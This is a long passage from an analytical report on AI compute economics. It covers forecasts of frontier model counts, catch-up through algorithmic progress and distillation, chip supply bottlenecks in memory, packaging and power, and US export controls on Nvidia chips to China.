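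A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected a median of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. If the count doubles yearly between those dates, it will be about 120 at the end of 2028, inside Kumar and Manning's range of 45 to 148. Both forecasts rely on Epoch's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Fewer models come close to the largest training run. Historically, a median of three models a year were within a factor of ten of it, and Epoch expects 11 in 2030 if the weak upward trend continues.

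Both forecasts are hard to check against the present. There seems to be no reliable count for late 2026, partly because leading developers rarely disclose their training compute. Epoch's index lists no estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last firm figures, from April 2025, are about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. For the number above 10^25 to reach 165 by the end of 2028, developers would have to release about 37 such models a year from April 2025.

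Cost should not prevent that, since a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $19 million at the October rental price and 40% utilisation. But some developers have had little reason to train at that size. Epoch's estimates for open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and OpenAI cluster between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If developers can stay competitive with these smaller runs, the forecasts will be too high, and a count based on 10^25 FLOP will miss several of the strongest open models.

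There are fewer developers than models because one company may release several models. Kumar and Manning expected more developers to train at the largest scale and pointed to the newcomers xAI, Inflection and Mistral. Only xAI, listed as SpaceXAI, is among Epoch's five developers.

### Why matching a model is cheaper than leading

Better software reduces the training compute a given capability requires. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites the move to transformers, the network design behind today's language models, as an example. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of the rate. Epoch found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, a gain of 2.8× a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed 4×, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated 3×.

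If software becomes 3× more efficient each year and the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.49× a year, the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls by a factor of about 4.5 a year. The cost of the largest runs has meanwhile grown 3.5× a year. At these rates, a year after a $190 million run, matching its capability would cost about $42 million, while the largest run would cost about $665 million.

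| Years later | Cost of matching the original model | Cost of a frontier run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $190 million | $190 million |
| 1 | $43 million | $670 million |
| 2 | $10 million | $2.3 billion |
| 3 | $2 million | $8.1 billion |

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) names two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that more developers can afford to train a model of a given quality. The performance effect is that every developer, including the richest, gets a better model for the same money.

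Suppose one developer has $10 million for a training run and another has $1 billion. After three years of these gains, the smaller budget will buy nearly as much as the larger one does today. But the larger budget will still buy a hundred times as much, so the richer developer can train a better model than before and will probably reach any new capability first.

The performance effect may be stronger than this example suggests. In *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, researchers at MIT FutureTech tested individual software improvements and found that those behind most of the past decade's gains save proportionally more compute in larger runs, so a developer with small runs benefits less from them. The improvements that help equally at every size added up to a gain of less than 10×, under a tenth of the total the researchers extrapolated to 2025.

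Some followers trail the frontier by much less than the years this arithmetic implies. The table gives Epoch's estimates for five models. Epoch calls its estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
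| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the compute. If software improves 3× a year, an elevenfold reduction in compute should take 2.2 years.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, proposes a much faster rate for followers. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed to match an existing capability falls by a factor of perhaps 16 to 60 a year. Even at those rates, an elevenfold saving takes seven to eleven months, slightly longer than Moonshot took.

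The gap between 3× and 60× is plausible because a follower can build on the leader's work. A leader runs many experiments before its final training run, and a follower who learns which method worked can skip most of them. A follower can also train on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation. A capable model writes out solutions to many problems, and a smaller model learns to predict them, which takes much less compute than finding them by trial and error. DeepSeek demonstrated this in January 2025, when it used about 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1 to improve small models from Alibaba and Meta.

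Open-weight models lower the cost of entry further, since a company can download one and adapt it without a large training run of its own. All these savings depend on someone else having trained the first model. The table's compute figure for a follower excludes the compute the leader used to produce the results the follower relied on.

Some of the apparent catching up may also be due to how models are tested. Developers can train for the kinds of problems that appear in benchmarks, so a model that matches a leading model's score may do worse on work that no benchmark covers.

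### What DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million paid for

The best-known evidence that training had become cheap is DeepSeek's estimate, in its technical report of December 2024, that training DeepSeek-V3 cost $5.576 million. The company used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. It calculated the cost from 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

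The number of hours is believable. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Training would have cost $7.6 million at the October 2026 rental price for an H100.

DeepSeek said the $5.6 million left out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure also assumes a rental price for the chips, so it doesn't show what DeepSeek paid for them. Buying 2,048 H100s with their servers and network would cost about $72 million at the price per chip of Colossus 1, not including salaries. Many readers compared the $5.6 million with American developers' total budgets, which mostly cover costs the figure leaves out.

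DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 4% of the chip-hours of the final run in the 10^26 FLOP example. An updated version of R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, scored 142 on Epoch's index in May 2025, 16 points above the original GPT-4. A company with a few thousand chips and very good engineers could therefore produce a model better than the best one from two years earlier. DeepSeek also let anyone download the updated R1.

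### How far behind open-weight models are

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points, on Epoch AI's general index. Epoch AI had earlier measured a gap of three months, or seven points. It describes the change since October 2025 as a slight widening, but a difference this small may not mean much.

The lag is longer in cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the lag at six to seven months. At the time, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index was Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

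Government testers got similar results with its predecessor, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short cyber tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer exercises, in which a model must move through a simulated network, it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for earlier open models, so by its tests open models were catching up. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

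Measuring the lag in months can hide a large difference in what models can do, because progress is uneven. Two closed models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing. Being half a year behind matters much more just after such a jump. The lag is also the time between public releases, so it leaves out models that closed developers use internally before release.

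How many people can use a capability depends more on how soon an open-weight model matches it than on how many developers reach the frontier. Once a model's weights are public, anyone with enough chips to run it can use it, and running it takes a small fraction of the chips needed to train it. Few developers release such models, and they have no obligation to continue.

### Whether the frontier still needs the largest machines

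The lead of the richest developers depends partly on the belief that bigger clusters produce better models. In May 2026, Lockwood argued that they had stopped doing so around the end of 2024. Lockwood's main example is a very large OpenAI model, which Lockwood doesn't name but which matches GPT-4.5 in dates and price. Microsoft had built a new supercomputer for the successor to GPT-4. OpenAI released the model in February 2025, announced two months later that it would withdraw it, and shut off access in July.

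The model was also expensive to run, costing 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. Lockwood infers that one copy of the larger model needed about 120 H100s, assuming that a copy of GPT-4o fitted on one server with eight H100s and that OpenAI's profit margins on the two models were similar.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's first reasoning model had been a success. Lockwood thinks OpenAI trained it on a smaller, older cluster, because Microsoft had mentioned only one new giant cluster and the two models came out too close together to have shared it. That inference is reasonable but indirect, and there is better evidence that reasoning training can add a lot of capability without a larger base model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model. After pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of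 training, the two were about equally good at predicting text, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards correct solutions.

Lockwood's other reason is that a large run can go wrong in unpredictable ways, and a developer would rather find that out after a few hours than after several weeks. Lockwood sees developers choosing moderately sized models that they can train in hours or days.

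Lockwood thinks companies are still building giant sites mostly because of sunk costs. Microsoft bought land for its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in mid-2023, shortly after GPT-4 had seemed to prove the value of scale, and planned to complete the site in 2026. Since a large site takes years to build, those that opened in 2026 are weak evidence of what their owners now believe. Owners could also use a cluster that nobody needed for training to run finished models for customers. Epoch estimates that demand for tokens is growing about 10× a year, while the capacity to supply them is growing 3× to 4×.

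### The return of pretraining

The evidence since May has gone against part of Lockwood's argument. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

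More compute alone can hardly explain a sevenfold faster fall in loss if OpenAI had been enlarging its runs all along. Under the power law that relates loss to compute, the yearly growth factor for compute would have to rise to roughly its seventh power. If that factor had been 5, the new one would have to be nearly 80,000, so better training methods would have to account for most of the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a similar comment from METR that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

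*gw's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, proposes a more ordinary explanation. The user gw writes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and fixed the problem around March 2026. It could then apply two years of research at once, on chips it had already accumulated. This is arithmetically possible. If OpenAI's pretraining runs had been growing by only 1.5× a year, growth of 17× a year would be enough to make the fall seven times faster, even without better methods. OpenAI's total computing capacity had grown about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, so it could have expanded its runs that quickly for a short time, until the spare chips were in use.

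Gw's account weakens Lockwood's main evidence, because if OpenAI had trouble carrying out large runs, GPT-4.5's disappointing results are weak evidence of how well a successful large run can do. But Cotra and Denain's analysis doesn't establish that the new models needed the largest clusters, and it covers only one company. In December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it also falls over time. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, also notes that pretraining loss does not reflect what models gain from reinforcement learning, which is where Lockwood's argument is strongest.

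Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend on Google DeepMind's internal capability index. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) attributes this to more compute and organisational investment, but does not separate the two causes. The additional compute may not have gone into a single very large training run.

That last distinction resolves much of the dispute. Lockwood argues against building the largest single machines, while the evidence from Google and from developers' budgets concerns total computing power. Epoch reports that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, and it sees the same pattern at other developers. Most experiments are much smaller than a final run, so a developer can spread them over many moderate clusters, but it still has to pay for all the clusters. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third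 quarter of 2026, enough to rent the chips for more than 50 of the example runs, and its spending has been growing 4× a year.

### What "few" can mean

Only a few developers can expect to reach new capabilities first. Doing so takes a large and growing amount of computing power across experiments, training and serving customers, whether or not the final training run needs a record-breaking cluster. Four or five companies had that much at the end of 2025, and others will find it hard to raise the money. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

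DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have trained very capable models with less than 10^25 FLOP of compute, and have typically reached the leaders' general level within about half a year. The evidence therefore does not support the stronger claim that only a few organisations can train such models. A government that wants to know who might have a particular capability in a year should count many more than five developers, along with everyone who can run an open-weight model.

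The followers' speed is less reliable than the leaders' advantage in compute, because it depends on what leaders publish or let others learn from their models' outputs, and on whether followers can get enough chips for their own experiments.

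## Where the supply of AI clusters can be held up

A developer that has the money for a cluster may still be unable to get one, because a few companies make the essential parts and have promised much of their future output to other buyers. In 2026 the scarcest part is memory. SK hynix, a South Korean maker of the fast memory in AI chips, said in October that it had in effect sold out through 2029, counting orders still under negotiation (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*).

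A shortage like this ends once suppliers have had the money and time to build more plants. But if a single company makes an essential machine, a government that controls its exports can cut off another country for many years. A local limit, such as a power grid with no room for another large site, stops construction only in that place.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Latest share | Time to add supply | Main kind of limit |
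|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML | All | Chinese machines unlikely before 2030 | Monopoly |
| Processor dies | TSMC | About 90% of advanced production | Several years for a new plant | Near-monopoly |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50%, 33% and 18% of revenue (spring 2026) | Relief expected in late 2028 at the earliest | Shortage |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Most leading AI chips | Nearly fivefold growth in two years | Shortage, eased in 2025 |
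| Chip design and software | Nvidia, Google with Broadcom, Amazon, AMD | Nvidia has at most about 80% of installed capacity | Years to design a chip and adapt software | Cost of switching |
| Networking | Nvidia, Broadcom and others | | | Tied to the choice of chip |
| Power | Local utilities, on-site plants | | 3 to 5 years for a large expansion | Local |

The memory shares come from the market research firm Counterpoint Research, as reported in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026). Most of the other figures are Epoch AI's estimates or follow from them.

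### Lithography and processor dies

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Its short wavelength lets chip makers print the finest patterns in a single exposure. Without EUV, they need several exposures on an older machine to print the same pattern, which is slower, costs more and leaves more room for error. Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Even a rich buyer cannot get around ASML's monopoly quickly, so its EUV machines are an obvious target for export controls.

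TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, uses these machines to make the processor dies for most leading AI chips. Most of its advanced plants are in Taiwan, so a war or blockade there could stop most of the world's AI chip production.

In ordinary times, however, the supply of processor dies has not limited AI much. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, the four largest designers of AI chips, used only about 12% of the world's advanced dies in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The plants that make these dies also make processors for phones, PCs and network equipment. Although the plants were busy, AI chip designers could get more dies by outbidding other customers, without waiting for a new plant.

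That may not work for much longer. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, moves to the newer 3 nm process, which will increase demand for the most advanced plants. If AI's use of advanced dies doubled every year from its 2025 level, after three years it would nearly equal the total output of 2025. New plants will add to supply in the meantime, but each takes several years to build and equip.

### From transistors to memory and packaging

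The processor dies in an AI chip have to receive data quickly and exchange results with one another. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) delivers data quickly by stacking memory dies and placing the stack right beside the processor. Advanced packaging connects the processor dies to one another and to the memory stacks. In TSMC's version, called CoWoS, the dies and stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with thousands of short, densely packed wires.

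These parts now cost much more than the processor dies. Epoch AI estimated the costs for chips from the four largest designers.

| Share of component costs | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 52% | 63% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Processor dies | 14% | 13% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% |

By the end of 2025, chip designers were spending nearly five times as much on memory as on processor dies. Their total spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. The exact shares depend on prices that suppliers don't publish. Even if memory prices were at the low end of Epoch's range and all other component prices were at the high end, memory would still have made up 54% of the cost.

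Much of this follows from joining several dies into one chip. Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, has 288 GB of HBM, about twice the 141 GB of the older H200. But the B300 also has two processor dies where the H200 has one, so the memory per die has hardly changed. A designer who adds silicon to gain speed also needs more memory to supply it with data, and a larger interposer to hold everything.

The four designers used more than 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging in 2025. They could outbid phone makers for processor dies, but there were few other buyers to outbid for HBM and advanced packaging, so the total number of AI chips could grow only as fast as the suppliers of those two inputs expanded.

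### How the packaging shortage eased

Packaging ran short first. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, but Epoch collected industry estimates of 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025.

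The shortage eased during 2025, and the four designers' share of the supply fell to roughly 80–85%. Packaging was probably easier to expand than chip fabrication because the wires on an interposer are much coarser than transistor features, so they can be made without EUV machines.

Larger packages could use up the new capacity. TSMC plans to offer packages up to 5.5 times the area of the largest single die in 2026, 9.5 times in 2027 and 14 times in 2028. The largest 2028 package will take up about 2.5 times as much of a wafer as the largest 2026 one, so TSMC will need about 2.5 times the capacity to make the same number of its largest chips. Each of those chips will do more work, but a packaging fault will ruin more good dies and memory.

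Designers have alternatives to CoWoS. Intel sells one called EMIB, and TrendForce, a market research firm, describes others from the Taiwanese companies ASE and SPIL. Some connect neighbouring dies through small silicon bridges instead of one large interposer. ASE says its version with bridges fits more than 200 times as many connections into the same space as conventional packaging. These alternatives make packaging less of a monopoly than lithography, though a designer has to plan for a particular method early.

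### The memory shortage of 2026

HBM became the tighter constraint in 2025, and by 2026 the shortage had spread to every kind of memory. HBM is made of DRAM dies, and DRAM is also the working memory of phones, PCs and servers. The same three companies dominate both markets. Samsung had 37.8% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, SK hynix 28.7% and the American company Micron 20.6%, according to TrendForce figures in 박 (2026), *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*.

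HBM brings in only a small part of this revenue. The investment firm Bernstein used Korean export statistics to estimate that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in that quarter and SK hynix sold $7.6 billion (권, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, 2026). That is about 12% of Samsung's DRAM revenue and 14% of SK hynix's. AI data centers also need a lot of ordinary DRAM for their servers. TrendForce attributes the quarter's price rises to North American cloud companies, which ordered more server memory even after negotiating long-term contracts. World DRAM revenue rose 24.5% in three months, to more than $192 billion (Evertiq, *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering*, 2026).

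Multi-year supply agreements and AI orders already placed take up about half of the available memory capacity, according to the market research firm IDC, whose December forecast 凤凰网 covers in *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026). This figure is not quite AI's share of all memory, because some of the multi-year agreements may cover other uses.

Buyers of cheap phones are among those who lose out. IDC expects shipments of low-priced phones to fall by two thirds, from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. It expects the average price of a phone to rise 28.7% in 2026 and another 16.5% in 2027, to $682, partly because the average will include fewer cheap models (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). IDC also expects PC shipments to fall 11.2% in 2027 (Hunt, 2026, *Think PC prices are bad now?*).

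Forecasts for the end of the memory shortage keep moving later. In December 2025, IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) warned that it could last well into 2027. A year later, IDC expected no relief before the second half of 2028. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports that SK hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030. The company benefits when customers believe this, since it is asking them to sign long contracts, but it also has a technical argument. HBM takes more manufacturing resources than ordinary memory, and each new generation of the process adds less output than the last, so new plants increase supply by less than their size suggests.

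SK hynix is also preparing for the possibility that demand will be weaker than it expects. It is building the shells of new plants early, but will open the clean rooms in phases and install equipment only as demand requires, as 권 and 박 (2026) report in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*. Memory makers have often built too much in good years and then sold at a loss. Their caution protects them from another glut, but they may expand more slowly than AI companies would like.

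SK hynix says customers want more than twice as much HBM as it can supply. Buyers in a shortage often order more than they need, so real demand may be lower. Even so, some customers have begun to change their chip designs so that the available memory is enough for more chips, and are considering stacks of eight dies instead of twelve. A supplier with 960 memory dies can build 80 stacks of twelve or 120 stacks of eight. The 120 smaller stacks are enough for 50% more AI chips if each chip uses the same number of stacks. Each chip then has less memory, but newer, higher-capacity dies can make up for much of the loss.

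The three HBM suppliers compete with one another. SK hynix's share of HBM revenue fell from 64% to 50% in the year to spring 2026, and Samsung's rose from 21% to 33% in a single quarter. If Bernstein's estimate is right, Samsung took the lead that summer. TrendForce reported in June that SK hynix had run into signal problems with HBM4, its newest generation, which delayed customers' approval. SK hynix then moved some of its capacity to ordinary DRAM. This competition helps buyers if one supplier falls behind, but all three would have to expand to end the shortage.

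Governments can also restrict the supply of HBM, because all three suppliers are South Korean or American. Since US export controls closed most of the Chinese market to these suppliers, HBM has been the main limit on Huawei's production of AI chips.

### Nvidia and custom chips

Nvidia's position is strong, but several other companies also design AI chips. According to the OECD, Nvidia had 90% of the GPU market in 2023, but that market excludes the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves. Based on Epoch AI's ownership estimates, Google's TPUs alone supplied about 19% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, leaving at most about 80% for Nvidia.

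Nvidia's software makes it hard for customers to switch to other companies' chips. Programmers have used CUDA, its platform for running calculations on GPUs, since before AlexNet. A developer that switches has to adapt its training system and work out how to use the new hardware efficiently. Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia, so a developer with enough skilled engineers can do this work. For a small team, the extra work may cost more than cheaper chips would save.

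Google develops its TPUs with Broadcom, an American chip company. Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs the Trainium chips with help from partners such as Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI. Both companies save the margin that Nvidia would charge, and they can fit the chips to their own networks. They also have a stronger position in negotiations with Nvidia, because they can threaten to buy less.

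Custom chips give much less protection against a shortage, because they depend on the same dies, memory and packaging. Nvidia's share of the world's HBM grew from roughly 45% in early 2024 to more than 75% in late 2025. If Google wants to make many more TPUs while memory is sold out, it has to get HBM that Nvidia or another designer would otherwise have used. Custom chips therefore affect who gets AI computing power and what they pay for it more than they affect the total supply. They can raise the total only by doing more work per gigabyte of memory or per wafer.

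A developer that switched entirely from Nvidia to Google would still be exposed to a disaster at TSMC, which makes both companies' chips. To reduce that risk, it would need chips from another manufacturer, such as Samsung or Intel, but neither makes leading AI chips in comparable numbers.

The choice of chip also determines much of the network. Between racks, a buyer can use Ethernet, an open standard for which several companies sell equipment, often with switch chips from Broadcom. Within a scale-up domain, the links come with the chips, so a developer that wants Nvidia's large domains depends on Nvidia for both chips and links. Epoch calls networking equipment a significant input but has not estimated its supply, so it is hard to tell how often a lack of network parts has delayed a cluster.

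### Power and grid connections

In 2024 Epoch AI forecast that power would be the first limit on the growth of training runs this decade, followed by chip manufacturing. Globally, packaging and memory ran short first, and power has mostly limited particular places.

In the United States, supplying a very large AI site with power is difficult mainly because so much is needed in one place. The country's power stations produced 477 GW on average in 2023, so a 5 GW site would use about 1% of its electricity. But 5 GW was the combined peak capacity of nearly 300 data centers in Northern Virginia, the country's largest data-center region. One new site of that size would have doubled the region's data-center load, which had taken many years to reach that level. The head of NextEra, a large American utility, said at the time that finding a site for a 5 GW data center would be difficult, though places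 for 1 GW existed.

Local grids also expand much more slowly than AI clusters. Dominion, the main utility in Northern Virginia, was planning for its data-center load to grow 10% to 15% a year. At 15%, the load would double in five years. If the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers kept doubling every year, they would grow 32-fold over the same period.

A company can solve a power shortage with money only if it plans early. Epoch estimated that a developer willing to pay for new gas or solar power could greatly expand its supply in three to five years. Recent power stations above 3 GW took about five years to build. By 2030, the equipment needed to power the chips would cost about 40% as much as the chips. The delay is a bigger problem than the cost for a company that wants its next cluster in two years.

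Building beside a power station does not always solve the problem either. Amazon bought a data-center campus in Pennsylvania with a contract for up to 960 MW from the nuclear plant next door. Two utilities tried to cap the supply at 300 MW, arguing that the arrangement let Amazon avoid its share of grid costs. SpaceXAI chose to build its own power plant in Memphis, and other developers have spread their chips over several sites.

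The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 lists both local and worldwide limits on data center growth. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, the agency expects data centers to double their electricity use by 2030, with growth held back by slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and the agency expects some never to be built. Developers may have planned some of them only to have a choice of sites.

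SK hynix's finance chief expects cloud companies' secured power capacity to more than double in 2027 and their capital spending to grow by more than 60%. If that is right, the largest buyers are finding power fast enough to need many more chips, although the forecast comes from a company that wants to sell them memory.

### Who gains from a shortage

In a shortage, buyers who can commit money years in advance get supplied first. SK hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 customers, including the largest cloud companies, and these cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The contracts usually run for five years, and some customers have asked for longer terms. They keep the price within a set range and require a deposit to ensure that customers place the orders they planned.

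Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK hynix, including the EUV machines from ASML, in return for secured supply. A cloud company with large profits from other businesses can afford this, but a new AI developer usually cannot.

Customers with long-term contracts also pay less than others when prices rise. TrendForce says price ceilings in these contracts cover about half of all DRAM purchases. It expects contract prices for DRAM, including HBM, to rise another 15% to 20% in the last quarter of 2026. Customers without a ceiling are more exposed to that increase.

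Smaller AI developers usually buy finished chips or rent them from a cloud company rather than buying memory themselves, so their supply depends on how much Nvidia or the cloud company has reserved and which customers it serves first. The OECD expects companies that own their infrastructure and work at several stages of the AI supply chain to cope better with disruptions than smaller competitors. Google, for example, covers every stage from chip design to finished models.

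The suppliers have gained even more than their largest customers. SK hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62.8 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, or 80% of its revenue. Smaller Taiwanese companies profited too, because the three leaders had moved production to newer kinds of memory and left older kinds scarce. Nanya, the largest of these Taiwanese companies, increased its DRAM revenue by 59.9% in one quarter.

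Long contracts become a burden if demand falls. Chip rents fell in November 2026 while memory makers were still sold out, because the chips for rent already existed and the memory contracts cover chips that designers have yet to build. If rents keep falling, a cloud company could owe years of payments for memory used in chips that earn less than it planned. A developer that rents by the month would then get cheap computing power without having paid for any of the expansion.

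## Export controls and China's attempt to build clusters from weaker chips

Chips are the main shortage for Chinese AI developers trying to build frontier clusters. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, judges that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms and electricity generation. But since October 2022, US export rules have limited which AI chips Chinese companies can buy. China is therefore the best available test of whether control over chips decides who can build frontier AI, but the test is imperfect because many restricted chips have reached Chinese developers anyway.

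### How the rules define a powerful chip

The October 2022 rule restricted chips based on how fast they calculate and how fast they exchange data with other chips, both of which matter in a cluster. It measured calculating speed with a score now called total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Exporters needed a licence for any chip that scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange at least 600 GB per second with other chips. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, narrowly met both thresholds. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and it can exchange exactly 600 GB per second with other chips.

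A chip that fell below either limit was exempt from the rule. Nvidia therefore made the A800 and H800 for China, versions of the A100 and H100 that calculated as fast as the originals but had links of only 400 GB per second. Good engineers could work around the slower links, as DeepSeek did when it trained V3 on H800s.

In October 2023, the US government dropped the link-speed test. A chip now requires a licence if it scores at least 4,800, or if it scores at least 1,600 and its performance density (its score divided by its die area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. A lower tier covers some chips just under these limits.

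The density test is aimed at buyers who would join many small chips into a cluster. An H100 scores about 15,800 on a die of 814 mm², which gives a density of 19. If Nvidia split the design into four chips, each would score less than 4,000 but still have a density of 19, so the rule would cover them.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had only 15% of the H100's processing performance score but faster memory. That made it poor for training but useful for inference, which often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed.

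The United States also restricts what China needs to make its own chips. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and foreign manufacturers such as TSMC may not make advanced AI chips for Chinese companies. Epoch AI finds that SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. In December 2024, the US government added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the controls.

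### Why few H200s reached China

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, more than six times that of the H20. McGuire calculated that if Nvidia exported three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power from them than it could make itself in a year until 2028 or 2029.

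In July 2026, a senior US official told Congress that exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China had been "minimal" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's US licence covered up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside mainland China.

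In November, Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China without explanation. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts Nvidia's sales of these licensed chips at $2.4 billion in the quarter to late October. It also cites Reuters reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, and that several major internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

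Those figures are hard to reconcile. At $26,000 each, roughly the price of an H100, 600,000 chips would be worth nearly $16 billion. Nvidia may not have recorded most of them as sales, or the figure for Hong Kong may be too high. If that figure is right, the chips in storage have about two thirds of the computing power that Epoch expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce in 2026.

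Beijing seems to have been a bigger obstacle to H200 sales in China than Washington. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say the head of the export-control agency pressed staff to approve sales faster. Beijing was holding back imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies wanted the chips. McGuire had thought China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. That now looks less likely, since Beijing was offered the better H200 and still kept most of them out.

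### Smuggling and rented chips

Some Nvidia chips reach China without a licence. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement of the smuggling. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules. Senators are investigating Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. The committee has authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

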